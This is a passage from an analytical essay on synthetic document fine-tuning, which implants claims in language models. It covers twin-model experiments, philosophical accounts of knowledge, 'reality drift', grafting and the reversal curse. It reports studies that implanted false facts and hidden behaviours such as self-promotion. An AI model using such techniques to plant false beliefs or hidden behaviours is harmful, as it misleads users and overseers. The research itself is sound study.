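One copy of the model trains on documents that name Mira Osk as the designer of the bridge. A second copy trains on the same documents in the same order, with "Ilse Tarn" in place of "Mira Osk". Suppose that, when asked who designed the bridge, the first copy answers "Osk" 92 per cent of the time and the second 3 per cent. Both sets of documents mention the bridge equally often, in the same genres and tone, so the difference of 89 points is due to the name each copy was trained on. The experimenter should also count how often the second copy answers "Tarn". If it does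 so only half of the time, something about "Osk" makes it easier to learn, which the "Osk" percentages alone would not show.

Some claims have no neutral opposite on which to train the twin model. If one model is trained on an inverse cube law of gravity and its twin on the true inverse square law, the twin's training agrees with what it learned in pre-training, while the first model's contradicts it. Training the twin on another false law, such as an inverse fourth power law, would make the comparison fairer, although no choice makes the two laws equally plausible.

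The wording of the opposite claim matters too. Adding a warning to the Osk documents that the story is false would not teach the model the opposite. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a large Qwen model on documents about six fabricated claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Average belief in the claims, measured by 50 questions for each, rose from 2.5 per cent to 92.4 per cent. When they surrounded the same documents with detailed statements that the content was false, belief still reached 88.6 per cent.

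Adding the true version of events, including the real winner's name, brought the figure down only to 39.9 per cent. New documents that denied the claim within the sentence itself ("Ed Sheeran did not win") left belief at 0 and 7 per cent for the two claims tested. So a contrast twin's documents should name Tarn and never mention Osk. If they mention Osk to deny her role, that twin may learn her name too, and the gap between the twins will be smaller than the claim's actual effect.

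The noise that *TRAP* describes also affects twins. One remedy is to repeat the training with different random settings. Another is to invent twenty bridges, give each two possible designers, and flip a coin for each bridge to decide which twin learns which designer. Two training runs then yield twenty comparisons. This seems feasible, since Slocum and colleagues inserted 40 claims into one smaller model for another experiment.

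No published study appears to run the full twin design on factual claims, with matched documents, opposite claims and repeated runs. The pairs in *Hubble* and those of Huang and colleagues differ in whether a text was in the training data, not in what it claimed. Mayne and colleagues compare assertions with denials, but they wrote separate documents for the denials that worked. Similar designs are better established outside factual claims. Anthropic reports that two models given identical fine-tuning can end up with different values if they were first trained on different written descriptions of intended behaviour. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes training on liberal and on conservative conversations, which shifted opinions less on questions further from the training topics.

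### Readier to guess, or reminded

Comparing twins helps show whether training did more than make a model readier to guess. This is a realistic concern, since Sutradhar and Roger found that SDF on a single false claim made models worse at telling 24 real things from 24 fictional ones when asked whether each was real. But a general readiness to accept invented things would affect both twins alike, so it couldn't make one answer "Osk" and the other "Tarn" to a question that doesn't name anyone.

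A harder case is when fine-tuning revives something the model learned in pre-training. Suppose Osk is a real but obscure engineer mentioned on a handful of web pages. Before fine-tuning, the model almost never produces her name, so the baseline is low. Training on thousands of documents about the bridge might make the model more likely to produce the name, even if none of them contained it. To test for this, the experimenter needs a third copy of the model, trained on the same documents with the designer left out. The invented percentages below show how often each copy answers "Osk".

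| Designer named in the documents | If Osk is invented | If Osk is real but obscure |
|---|---|---|
| Mira Osk | 92% | 92% |
| Ilse Tarn | 3% | 3% |
| Nobody | 2% | 45% |

The gap between the twins is 89 points in both cases, because learning about Tarn has suppressed whatever the second twin had stored about Osk. Only the third copy distinguishes the two cases. If it answers "Osk" 45 per cent of the time, the name came from earlier training and the fine-tuning acted at least partly as a reminder. Removing the adapter would wrongly suggest that the adapter had contained the name, because the answer would disappear even though the name remained in the original weights.

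Whether a revived claim counts as retention of the fine-tuning depends partly on how retention is defined. The fine-tuning did produce a lasting state that helps cause the answer, but that state may only make an older state usable. A developer who wants to know what her documents added should therefore either combine the twin design with names that are certainly invented or train the third copy.

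### Looking for the cause in the weights

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to look for the cause of an answer inside the model. They run a model on a sentence such as "The capital of France is", then run it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "France", so that "Paris" becomes less probable. In a third run, they keep the noise but restore one internal state from the first run, and measure how much of the lost probability returns. Restoring states in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, had a large effect. The editing method ROME changes weights in those layers.

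In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing shows where to edit a fact. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers where tracing shows the strongest effect. In their experiments, the strength of that effect barely predicted whether an edit would succeed, and the choice of layer alone predicted it far better. Tracing shows which states carry information during one computation, whereas an edit succeeds wherever a change to the weights can alter the output. Zhang and colleagues (2025) still take editing to show that the places where a fact is written can be located and manipulated, but they add that repeated edits readily affect other facts.

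Huang and colleagues used a related technique to look for where models store memorised passages. They gave a treatment model the opening of a passage it had memorised, replaced the internal state at one token and one layer with the state from unrelated text, and checked whether the next word changed. Only some words of the passage depended on its opening in this way, and the share fell later in the passage. The model produced the rest through ordinary language modelling. The researchers conclude that no particular weights or mechanism are responsible for verbatim memorisation, which fits poorly with the idea that a model stores each fact in a specific place. They studied word-for-word passages in models of up to 6.9 billion weights, so their evidence can't show whether the same is true of facts in larger models.

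*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning leaves a detectable trace in the model's internal activity. Finding that trace doesn't show where the model stores the inserted claim, because the changed weights work only together with the rest. But a twin comparison can show that the training caused the answer without locating the claim, just as a drug trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows which cells it acts on.

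### Memory that only a question reveals

Wang and Li (2024), in *Schrodinger's Memory*, define memory by a model's inputs and outputs rather than by where it is stored. A model remembers something if it is asked a question similar to what it has seen before and its answer matches what it learned. They argue that whether the memory exists is indeterminate until someone asks. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned small models on 2,000 Chinese poems for 100 passes, then prompted them with only each poem's dynasty, author and title. The best model recited 1,938 of the poems in full.

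Variation in how a model recalls a sentence is a weak argument against the idea that fixed neurons store it. Fixed weights can produce varying answers, because questions differ in wording and the program usually picks each next token partly at random.

We have to query a model to find out what it remembers, but the weights of the twin models already differ before anyone asks about the bridge. Their training differed only in the name given in the documents. When one answers "Osk" and the other "Tarn", the answers reveal that existing difference and show that it came from fine-tuning. A single model reciting a well-known poem can't show this, since the poem may have been in its pre-training text.

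## Knowing as being constrained by the world

Suppose the Varnholt Bridge in the twin experiment is real, and a coin flip decides which copy of the model trains on "Osk" and which on "Tarn". Each copy then answers with the name in its documents, so the facts about the bridge have no effect on which name it gives. At most one copy is right, and only by luck. Few philosophers would say that this copy knows who designed the bridge.

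### Truth

A model cannot know any of the 24 false claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted, however firmly it retains them, because knowing requires truth. Philosophers call the verb "know" factive because "she knows that p" entails p, unlike "she believes that p". If anything, the training removed some knowledge, since Llama had the right law of gravity beforehand.

Nobody can check this condition by examining the model. An assistant that names a drug as the standard treatment no longer knows this once doctors abandon the drug, even though its weights have not changed.

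Asking the model whether it knows does not help either. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) put 13,000 questions to each of fifteen models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models judged true sentences correctly 85.7 per cent of the time when the sentences stood alone, and 92.1 per cent when a phrase such as "I know that" came first. The researchers concluded that these models did not firmly grasp the rule that knowledge implies truth. Newer models may do better, but using the word "know" correctly is a different ability from knowing who designed a bridge.

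### A causal link to the fact

A true belief is not always knowledge, because a guess can be right. Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that adding good reasons is not enough either. In a standard example, John mistakes a dog for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. A real sheep is standing out of sight behind the dog, so John has a reason for his belief, but it is true only by luck.

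Alvin Goldman's remedy, in "A Causal Theory of Knowing" (1967), was that a person knows an empirical fact p if and only if the fact that p is causally connected, in an appropriate way, with his believing p. Appropriate connections include perception, memory, and inferences in which the person correctly reconstructs how his evidence came about. The hidden sheep did not cause John's belief, so he doesn't know. The theory resembles Martin and Deutscher's account of remembering, published a year earlier, but it requires a causal chain that starts from the fact itself rather than from the person's learning the claim.

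One of Goldman's examples fits synthetic documents closely. Smith finds solidified lava across the countryside and infers that a nearby mountain erupted centuries ago. If the eruption left the lava there, Smith knows that it happened. But suppose someone removed all the lava, and a century later another man, who had never heard of the eruption, spread lava around to make it look as if the mountain had erupted. Smith would form the same true belief from the same kind of evidence, but he would not know. Similarly, when a developer picks a name from a list and orders thousands of obituaries for that person, the obituaries are not a result of the person's death, even if that person has died.

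An unbroken causal chain from an event to a true belief is not always enough for knowledge. Suppose a reporter sees something happen and writes it up, a printing error inserts the word "not", and a careless reader overlooks the "not". The event caused the reader's true belief, but Goldman denies that the reader knows it happened, because he has misunderstood how the belief reached him.

### Tracking

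Robert Nozick replaced the causal chain with two conditionals in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). On his account, S knows that p if and only if:

1. p is true;
2. S believes that p;
3. if p were false, S would not believe that p;
4. if p were true in slightly different circumstances, S would still believe that p.

A belief that meets the last two conditions tracks the truth, as a working thermometer tracks the temperature. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives the right reading when it is 20 degrees, but it fails the third condition.

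Nozick had to add a clause about methods. A grandmother sees her grandson and can tell that he is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her that he was well, and she would have believed them. Surely she knows that he is well when she sees him, so Nozick asks what she would have believed if he had been ill and she had used the same method, looking at him.

### The case against knowing an implanted truth

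SDF seems to fail the third condition, and the argument runs as follows.

1. An SDF pipeline writes documents for whatever claim its operator enters.
2. So the model would hold the claim even if the claim were false.
3. Nobody knows a claim that they would hold even if it were false.
4. So a model that retains a true implanted claim does not know it.

The evidence for the first premise is good. Sutradhar and Roger had a language model make up about 10,000 false claims in 31 subject areas, each with a true counterpart, and their pipeline wrote documents that treated whichever claim it was given as true. Training on such documents is not much more selective. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* describes training Qwen3-14B, an Alibaba model with 14 billion weights, on five false claims, including that Vesuvius erupted in 2015 and that Elizabeth II wrote a graduate textbook on the programming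 language Python. The model's average belief in these claims rose from 9.8 to 92.8 per cent. Earlier training makes a model somewhat resistant to implausible claims, but not to a claim about a bridge that was absent from its training data.

Philosophers have disputed the third premise. In a counterexample by Ernest Sosa, a man drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his block of flats and knows that it will soon be in the basement. He would have believed this even if the bag had snagged on the way down. Sosa concludes that knowledge instead requires safety, which means that the way the person formed the belief could not easily have led to a false one. The man's belief is safe because rubbish nearly always reaches the basement. A belief that depends on a name drawn from a list of 500 is unsafe, because almost any other draw would have produced a false belief. The conclusion therefore still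 holds for a developer who draws names from a list, even if safety replaces tracking. Safety also applies to mathematics, where it makes little sense to ask what a model would believe if a theorem were false, but we can ask whether the same procedure could have implanted a false theorem.

### Definitions written for language models

Some definitions of knowledge drop the third premise. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) translated five definitions from the philosophical literature into conditions on a language model. Tracking is not one of them, although the paper cites Nozick for a different definition.

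Crispin Sartwell holds that knowledge is true belief, but he sets strict conditions on what counts as belief. Adapted to language models, his view says that a model believes p if it gives p high confidence compared with the alternatives. It believes⁺ p if it also believes everything that follows from p and nothing that implies p is false. It knows p if p is true and it believes⁺ p. The origin of the belief doesn't matter, so if the name drawn at random happens to be right and the documents have installed it without contradictions, the model knows it.

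Few people or models could meet this standard. Fierro and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on the claim that platypuses are mammals. The model accepted the claim and answered that platypuses have fur. But it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that a platypus is not a mammal. By this standard, the model does not know that platypuses are mammals, and neither would most people who have never thought about the exception. The model does meet a weaker standard, which the researchers derive from J. L. Austin and which requires only that the relevant consequences probably hold.

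A second definition of knowledge requires the belief to be justified. The researchers suggest checking this by tracing the belief to training text that unambiguously states the claim, or by examining the model's reasoning for it. The first test is too easy to pass in the case of SDF, because 40,000 synthetic documents state the claim unambiguously regardless of who ordered them or why, just as the planted lava gave Smith a reason for his belief.

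Only Linda Zagzebski's definition, which is based on intellectual virtue, counts against the model. It requires the believer to reach the truth because of a motive to reach it. In her example, a judge follows an impeccable procedure but convicts the wrong man, perhaps because of fabricated evidence. Someone then secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer, so the right man goes to prison, but not because of the judge's virtue. To apply this definition to a language model, Fierro and colleagues propose showing that the model distinguishes reliable from unreliable training text, for example with a classifier trained on its internal activations.

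The existing evidence suggests that SDF models would do badly. Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama model to rate how machine-written 40 of their documents looked. It rated the documents for most claims as highly synthetic, often almost as synthetic as documents that opened with a warning saying they were. Training on these documents still changed the model's answers, and afterwards it rated documents about its own implanted claim as more realistic. Machine-written text can be accurate, but in experiments by Mayne and colleagues, even explicit warnings that the story was false did very little to stop training from implanting it.

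Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. The virtue definition had the most support, with 62 per cent of philosophers and 57 per cent of computer scientists agreeing with it. Fifty-two per cent of the computer scientists agreed with the true belief definition, while 49 per cent of the philosophers disagreed with it. Under the least popular definition, a model knows whatever its "knowledge bank" contains, which could count every assertion as knowledge. Eleven per cent of philosophers and 34 per cent of computer scientists said that language models at the time actually knew things.

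### The careful developer

The weakest step in the argument is from the first premise, about what the pipeline could write, to the second, about what it would have written if the claim had been false. The second premise depends on the person operating the pipeline.

Suppose the developer took Osk's name from the Varnholt town archive. If Tarn had designed the bridge, the archive would have listed Tarn, the developer would have entered "Tarn", and the model would now answer "Tarn". The model's belief therefore tracks the fact, even though the pipeline could have produced text about anyone, just as a newspaper's reports can track the facts even though its presses could print anything.

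People get most of their knowledge in this way. A child who learns the capital of Hungary from a teacher cannot check it, and would have believed the teacher about almost any other city. If the child knows, it is because the teacher would not have named another city. The teacher also doesn't have to believe what she teaches. Jennifer Lackey describes a creationist who teaches evolution accurately because she thinks she has a duty to present the best-supported theory. Her pupils come to know things that she does not believe. The language model that writes the documents could be in the same position.

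Philosophers disagree about what a listener needs to gain knowledge from testimony. Followers of David Hume require evidence that reports of that kind are usually true. Followers of Thomas Reid let the listener trust a speaker unless there is reason for doubt. Both views count against SDF as a source of knowledge, because the documents have no track record and their synthetic look is arguably a reason for doubt. But small children have no track records to go on either, and a standard under which they can't know anything from testimony is probably too high.

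A more specific problem is that the standard recipe supports the claim with fabricated sources. Even if Osk really designed the bridge, the obituaries, lectures and tourist guides that say so are made up. If the man who spread the lava had read about the eruption in old records and wanted to restore the landscape, the eruption would be a cause of Smith's belief. But Smith would still be wrong about how the lava got there, and Goldman requires him to get the important links right. A model that cites a non-existent obituary as its source is in Smith's position. The developer could reduce the problem by having the pipeline reword real sources instead of inventing them.

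The method's reliability also depends on how we describe it, and the same training run fits more than one description. The method is very unreliable if we describe it as "training on synthetic documents" and count the published experiments, which mostly implant falsehoods. It may be very reliable if we describe it as "training on claims that this developer has checked". Philosophers call this the generality problem, and they have not agreed on a solution.

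The reply from testimony succeeds, I think most readers will grant, at least against the claim that implanted truths can never be known.

 Nothing about SDF as such rules out knowledge. Whether this particular model knows depends on where its developer got the name.

It follows that no test of the weights alone can settle whether a model knows something. Suppose one developer copies "Osk" from the archive, while another draws it from a list and happens to get the right name. They use the same pipeline and random settings, so they produce identical documents and weights. Every test gives the same result for both models, but on Goldman's, Nozick's and Sosa's accounts, only the first model can know that Osk designed the bridge. Even if believers who are alike inside must be equally well justified, knowledge also requires truth, and the same weights would contain a falsehood if Tarn had designed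 the bridge. To support a claim of knowledge, the developer needs a record of her sources as well as test results.

| Account | What it adds to true belief | Right name drawn from a list | Right name taken from the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sartwell | The belief coheres with everything else the model believes | Knows, if it coheres | Knows, if it coheres |
| Justification, as Fierro and colleagues test it | Training text states the claim, or sound reasoning supports it | Knows | Knows |
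| Zagzebski | A motive to reach the truth explains the success | Does not know | Doubtful |
| Goldman | The fact helps cause the belief in an appropriate way | Does not know | Doubtful if the documents invent their evidence |
| Nozick | The belief tracks the fact | Does not know | Knows, if the archive is reliable |

### Claims about nobody

If Osk and the bridge are both invented, no archive can confirm the sentence "Mira Osk designed the Varnholt Bridge". Bertrand Russell would have called it false, because it implies that the bridge exists. P. F. Strawson would have said that it presupposes the bridge and so is neither true nor false. On either view the sentence is not true, so no model can know that Osk designed the bridge.

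Even if an engineer named Mira Osk turned out to have built a bridge at a real place called Varnholt, the model's answer would still not be about her. On Saul Kripke's account, a name refers to a person through a chain of speakers that leads back to the occasion when someone gave her the name, and the model's chain for "Mira Osk" leads back to a developer's list. Similarly, a man does not remember an accident if his apparent memory comes from a story that a stranger implanted and that happens to match it.

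Some researchers doubt that a language model's words refer to anything. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to continue the islanders' messages without ever seeing the things they talk about. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen replied that people also refer to things they have never encountered and could not identify. Drawing on Kripke and Hilary Putnam, they argued that people can do this because they picked up the words from a community that uses them. A model's training text also comes from such a community.

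If Bender and Koller are right, a model holds no claims about bridges, and we can study only its retention of patterns in text. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, "Paris" in a model's answer can refer to Paris, but "Osk" refers to nothing, just as it did in the documents. The model might still know that Osk designed the bridge according to a certain story, as people know that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street. SDF makes this less likely because its documents present the story as fact. The invented names make the causal test clean because there are no facts about them, but this also rules out knowledge.

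### Two readings of world constraint

"World constraint", the idea that the world should limit what a model holds, has two readings. On the first, what the model holds depends on the facts, so the model would hold something else if the facts were different. Goldman and Nozick each give a version of this reading. On the second, what the model holds has to fit the rest of its picture of the world without contradicting or damaging it. Sartwell's remark that "no belief stands in isolation" expresses this reading, and believing⁺ turns it into a test.

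A claim can satisfy either reading without the other. A skilled forger makes all the details consistent, and an SDF pipeline does much the same when it works from a detailed description of a false world. Conversely, Llama's belief that platypuses are mammals presumably came from sources that depended on the facts, but it conflicted with the model's belief about eggs.

To find out whether an implanted claim depends on the facts, experimenters have to investigate the developer. How well the claim fits the model's picture of the world depends on the model's own states, so they can test that directly. They can check whether the model draws the right consequences from the claim and whether the rest of its picture stayed intact after the claim was implanted.

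### Reality drift

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* contains the sharpest test of whether inserted knowledge survives. The experimenters give a model prompts such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compare the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next words. They adjust for the length of each answer, scale the two probabilities to sum to 1, and average over seven phrasings and several system prompts. The result, b(e), is the model's degree of belief that a thing e is real.

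They compute it for 50 real things, such as penicillin and Marie Curie, 49 from well-known fiction, such as Narnia, and 47 that they made up, such as Orrenhaus Labs. A web search confirmed that the made-up names matched nothing. Separation is then

Sep = (mean b over real things) − (mean b over unreal things),

and reality drift is the separation that a model loses in training. None of these things appears among the targets of the training, so a claim that fitted neatly into the model's picture should leave the separation unchanged.

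The main experiments trained models on documents describing a hidden behaviour, such as an undue concern for animal welfare or a habit of self-promotion. The only invented things the models were meant to accept as real were a company called Nexus Research and its model PRISM-4. After training, Qwen3-14B's separation of real from made-up things fell from 87.4 to 31.4 points, averaged over four behaviours. It gave the Tyrell Corporation, the android manufacturer in *Blade Runner*, a 53 per cent chance of being real, up from 3 per cent, and Harry Potter a 55 per cent chance, up from 1 per cent.

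Training on the five plain false facts did less harm. Separation fell from 87.3 to 67.4 points, partly because the model's confidence in real things also fell. Sutradhar and Roger found a larger loss in the smaller Qwen3-8B, from 0.938 to 0.620 on a similar measure where 1 is perfect. A version of SDF that puts the claim in the prompt kept more of the separation.

A later example from Goldman, published in 1976, suggests why this matters for knowledge. Henry looks at a real barn while driving through a district full of barn façades that he couldn't tell from real barns. The barn causes his belief in the ordinary way, but he doesn't seem to know that it is a barn, because he would have said the same of a façade. A model that accepts Osk but would also accept any other unfamiliar name is in a similar position, even if Osk is real and the developer found her in the archive.

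The Qwen models did somewhat better. After SDF, they assigned a 95 per cent probability to the implanted company and assistant being real, and about 59 per cent to the made-up things. They had evidently learned something about Nexus Research in particular, but had also become much more likely to accept names in general as real.

This measure is limited because the two offered words often receive very little of the model's probability. On Qwen, their median share was below 5 per cent for four of the seven phrasings. The experimenters therefore also let the models reply freely and had another model judge the replies, which increased the overall separation but did not change the ordering of the models. In OLMo-3-32B, an openly published model, SDF raised belief in famous fictional things from 4.7 to 39.8 per cent as measured by word probabilities. In its free replies, however, the model treated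 them as real only 2 per cent of the time, no more than before SDF. Some of the measured drift may therefore never appear in conversation.

### Grafting and document tags

Drift is not an unavoidable price of learning something false. The researchers suspect that SDF interferes with post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a chat assistant. They tested this with a method they call grafting. They train the adapter on the pre-trained model, before any post-training, and then add it to the finished assistant:

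θ_graft = θ_chat + Δ_base,

where θ_chat stands for the assistant's weights and Δ_base for the change learned on the pre-trained model. The table gives the separation of real from made-up things, in points.

| Model and training | Before | SDF on the assistant | Graft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, hidden behaviours | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, hidden behaviours | 78.0 | 22.6 | 66.1 |
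| Qwen3-14B, false facts | 87.3 | 67.4 | 80.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one hidden behaviour | 83.8 | 77.0 | 79.5 |

On the false facts, a weaker dose does not explain the graft's smaller drift. The graft did produce less belief in the claims than ordinary SDF, 81.8 per cent against 92.8. But at the point in ordinary SDF where the model's belief first matched the graft's, separation was 60.3 points, lower than at the end of training and far below the graft's 80.5. Dose may explain the difference in other cases. On OLMo's final chat model, the graft raised belief in the implanted company and assistant to only 48.3 per cent, against 92.6 for ordinary SDF, and it produced no belief in them in free replies.

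Better evidence comes from a Qwen model that the researchers trained on the documents before giving it their own, much shorter post-training. It accepted the implanted things as firmly as the other versions did, but its belief in other made-up things ended only 5 points above a control model's. So a model can learn that an invented company is real and still recognise other inventions. The order of training seems to matter more than the falsehood. The DeepSeek result, from a model with 284 billion weights, hints that size or heavier post-training also helps, but it comes from a single training run, and the implanting worked less well in that run.

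An easier precaution is to put a masked tag at the start of each document, which Slocum and colleagues also did. In Qwen3-14B, the tag cut belief in made-up things after SDF from 58.8 to 27.7 per cent, and belief in fictional things from 51.7 to 25.7 per cent. It also lowered scores for how clearly the model showed the trained behaviour, by 12.8 points on average. One explanation is that the model partly learns to associate the documents' content with the tag, which would protect the rest of its picture of the world by keeping the new material separate. On the second reading of world constraint, it is doubtful whether that would count as a success.

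### Spill-over from true facts

The experiments on drift used false or invented material, but fine-tuning on true claims can also do harm. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues warned in 2024 that fine-tuning on new facts can make a model hallucinate more, producing fluent but baseless statements even about things it previously had right. They also found that such training mostly teaches a model to make better use of what it already knows, as Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) summarise the work in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*.

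Pletenev and colleagues then measured the side effects. They took facts from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and kept those that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never got right in repeated attempts. They trained rank-1 adapters on 1 to 3,000 of these facts and tested each model on all 21,036 questions in their collection. The models learned nearly all the facts they were taught, at least up to 500 facts. But the more facts they learned, the worse they did on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The models also declined to answer far less often, and when certain answers were over-represented in the training data, they tended to give those answers to other questions.

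This could easily happen with the bridge. A model trained on thousands of documents about Osk might start to name her as the designer of other bridges. It would then have become less reliable about bridges, even if the developer had checked that every document was accurate.

Mixing in facts that the model already got right reduced the damage but slowed learning. With ten of these facts for each new one, the model learned only 48 per cent of the 3,000 new facts in the time allowed, compared with 98 per cent without them.

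More surprising claims seem to spread further into a model's other answers. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained models on single short texts, some of them absurd, and tested them on unrelated questions. After reading that bananas are vermilion, for example, a model might give vermilion as the colour of other things. The less probable the key word was before training, the more it tended to appear in unrelated answers. The claims that conflict most with what a model has already learned may therefore do the most damage to its other knowledge.

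Standard benchmarks do not reliably reveal such damage. Ordinary SDF on the five false facts caused an obvious drop in Qwen3-14B's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 62.1 to 29.7 per cent. But in the experiments by Sutradhar and Roger, every trained model scored within the margin of error of the original on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, including the models that had become much worse at telling real things from invented ones.

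## Using an inserted claim in reasoning

Like a person who knows who designed a bridge, a model that holds an inserted claim should be able to rephrase it, reverse it, combine it with other facts and use it in a task that never mentions it. If the model has only learned to recite the claim, it should start to fail as the questions become less like the training text.

Suppose a developer's documents state that Mira Osk designed the Varnholt Bridge and came from Lyon. The tests below are ordered roughly from closest to those documents to furthest from them.

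| Test | Question or task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Whose work is the crossing at Varnholt? | Recognise a familiar question in new words |
| Reversal | What did Mira Osk design? | Start from the other end of the claim |
| Two steps | In which country was the bridge's designer born? | Get from the bridge to Osk and on to Lyon, then add that Lyon is in France |
| Indirect consequence | In which language did the bridge's designer probably learn to read? | Add ordinary assumptions about childhood |
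| Rough estimate | About how many people lived in the designer's home town when she was a child? | Guess the decade and recall the size of Lyon |
| Practical task | Plan an exhibition about the bridge and list the archives to contact | Notice that the claim matters although nobody asked about it |

A right answer to one of the harder questions proves little on its own, because the model may have guessed. France, for example, is a fair guess for the home of a European engineer. The experimenter should therefore put the same question to a twin model whose documents name Ilse Tarn of Osaka. If one model answers "France" and the other "Japan", the inserted claims caused the difference in their answers.

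Wrong answers to questions that require two inserted facts also need careful interpretation, because they can result from failed recall as well as failed reasoning. If a model recalls each fact 90 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it recalls both only 81 per cent of the time. A score of 75 per cent on these questions would then indicate little trouble with reasoning.

### The reversal curse

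Early experiments found that models almost completely failed the reversal test, although it looks like the easiest of these tests after paraphrase. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented celebrities such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, on sets of 30 such facts, with 30 wordings of each. In one set the description always came before the name. The model then gave the right name 96.7 per cent of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1 per cent of the time when given the name. For facts trained with the name first, it scored 50 per cent in the trained direction and 0 in the other.

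A model might favor the right answer without producing it, so the researchers also looked at probabilities. In all twelve runs, across four sizes of GPT-3, models given a description assigned the right name no more probability than a random name from the same set. Using other model families, adding more data and including extra facts stated in both orders didn't help. The models could easily conclude "B is A" when "A is B" was in the prompt, so they were able to reverse a sentence but had not learned the reversed fact from training on one order.

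Berglund and colleagues' tentative explanation is that training on "A is B" adjusts what the model computes at A so that it predicts B better, but does not train it to predict A from B.

They found a milder version of the pattern in GPT-4, which correctly named a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time but named the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence because they did not know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text, and OpenAI may have trained the model not to identify private individuals.

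Later work showed that the reversal curse depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in a text as well as to continue it. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80 per cent and Llama scored 0. A modified form of fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words in reverse order but the names intact. These models did far better on reversal than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computing.

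SDF partly hides the problem because its documents can state a claim in both orders. An obituary mentions Osk before the bridge, while a tourist guide begins with the bridge. A model trained on both kinds of document may answer in both directions because it learned two associations, without being able to reverse either. To test whether it can reverse a claim, the experimenter has to keep one order out of the documents.

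### Stored but out of reach

A model can also store a text but be unable to answer questions about it in any direction. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li distinguish fitting the training text from being able to extract knowledge from it flexibly. They pre-trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, fine-tuned them on questions about some of those people, then asked about the rest.

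The result depended on how varied the biographies were. Allen-Zhu and Li report that the models answered more than 96 per cent of the questions when each person had five biographies, worded differently and with the sentences shuffled, but 9.7 per cent when each person had only one. Training the models to answer questions after pre-training couldn't make up for the lack of variety. Mixing the questions into pre-training raised the score with single biographies to over 85 per cent, but the researchers compare this to studying to pass the test.

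Variety also mattered in later, larger experiments. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2026) had a model choose its own ways of studying a document, such as making a timeline or writing a rhyme, and then trained on the results. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on obscure questions whose answers are in Wikipedia.

| Training on the relevant articles | Questions answered |
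|---|---|
| The articles themselves, repeated | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 26% |
| Generated questions and answers | 48% |
| Self-chosen study material | 66% |
| None, but with the article in the prompt | 66% |

Training on varied text worked as well for simple recall as putting the article in the prompt, but it helped much less with reasoning. On a set of questions about company accounts, many of which need calculation or inference, the best trained model scored 27 per cent, while the untrained model with the documents in its prompt scored 44 per cent.

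### Ripple effects

Reasoning with a new fact is even harder when it replaces an old one, because other facts have to change with it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues called these changes ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), and built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test for them. Its questions test whether a model meets Sartwell's requirement that a believer accept what follows from a belief.

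*RIPPLECOT* (2024) lists the benchmark's six categories. Suppose an experimenter edits a model to replace Tarn with Osk as the designer of the Varnholt Bridge.

- Logical generalisation covers facts that follow from the edit by the meaning of the relation. If Osk designed the bridge, the bridge belongs on the list of her works.
- Compositionality comes in two forms, both with two-step questions. One continues from the new answer ("Where was the bridge's designer born?"), and the other leads up to the edited subject ("Who designed the bridge on Varnholt's coat of arms?").
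- Subject aliasing repeats the question under another name for the bridge.
- Preservation checks that a new entry in a list leaves the old entries in place, so that Osk keeps her other bridges.
- Relation specificity checks that unrelated facts about the bridge, such as its length, stay the same.

Cohen and colleagues found that prominent editing methods often failed to update related facts. Putting the new fact in the prompt, which changes no weights, did best. According to *RIPPLECOT*, models do worst on two-step questions, and on a separate benchmark of questions with two to four steps, accuracy falls as the number of steps grows. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes logical generalisation as the most challenging category, so it isn't settled which kind of question is hardest.

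### Learning which words go together

A model that answers a plain question perfectly but fails at nearly everything else may have learned only that certain words occur together. Zhang, Li and Wu tested this in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024), using 20 pairs of facts about invented places. In one pair, Copperton is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lion.

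The facts appeared in two versions. The narrative version stated each fact directly, in ten different sentence patterns. The referencing version only implied it. An example with real places would be "London is coloured red, Paris is coloured green, Rome is coloured blue, and the capital of France is coloured green." Each city appears alongside France equally often, so counting which words appear together does not reveal the capital. To predict the last colour, the model has to connect France with Paris.

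One of their measures is the negation ratio,

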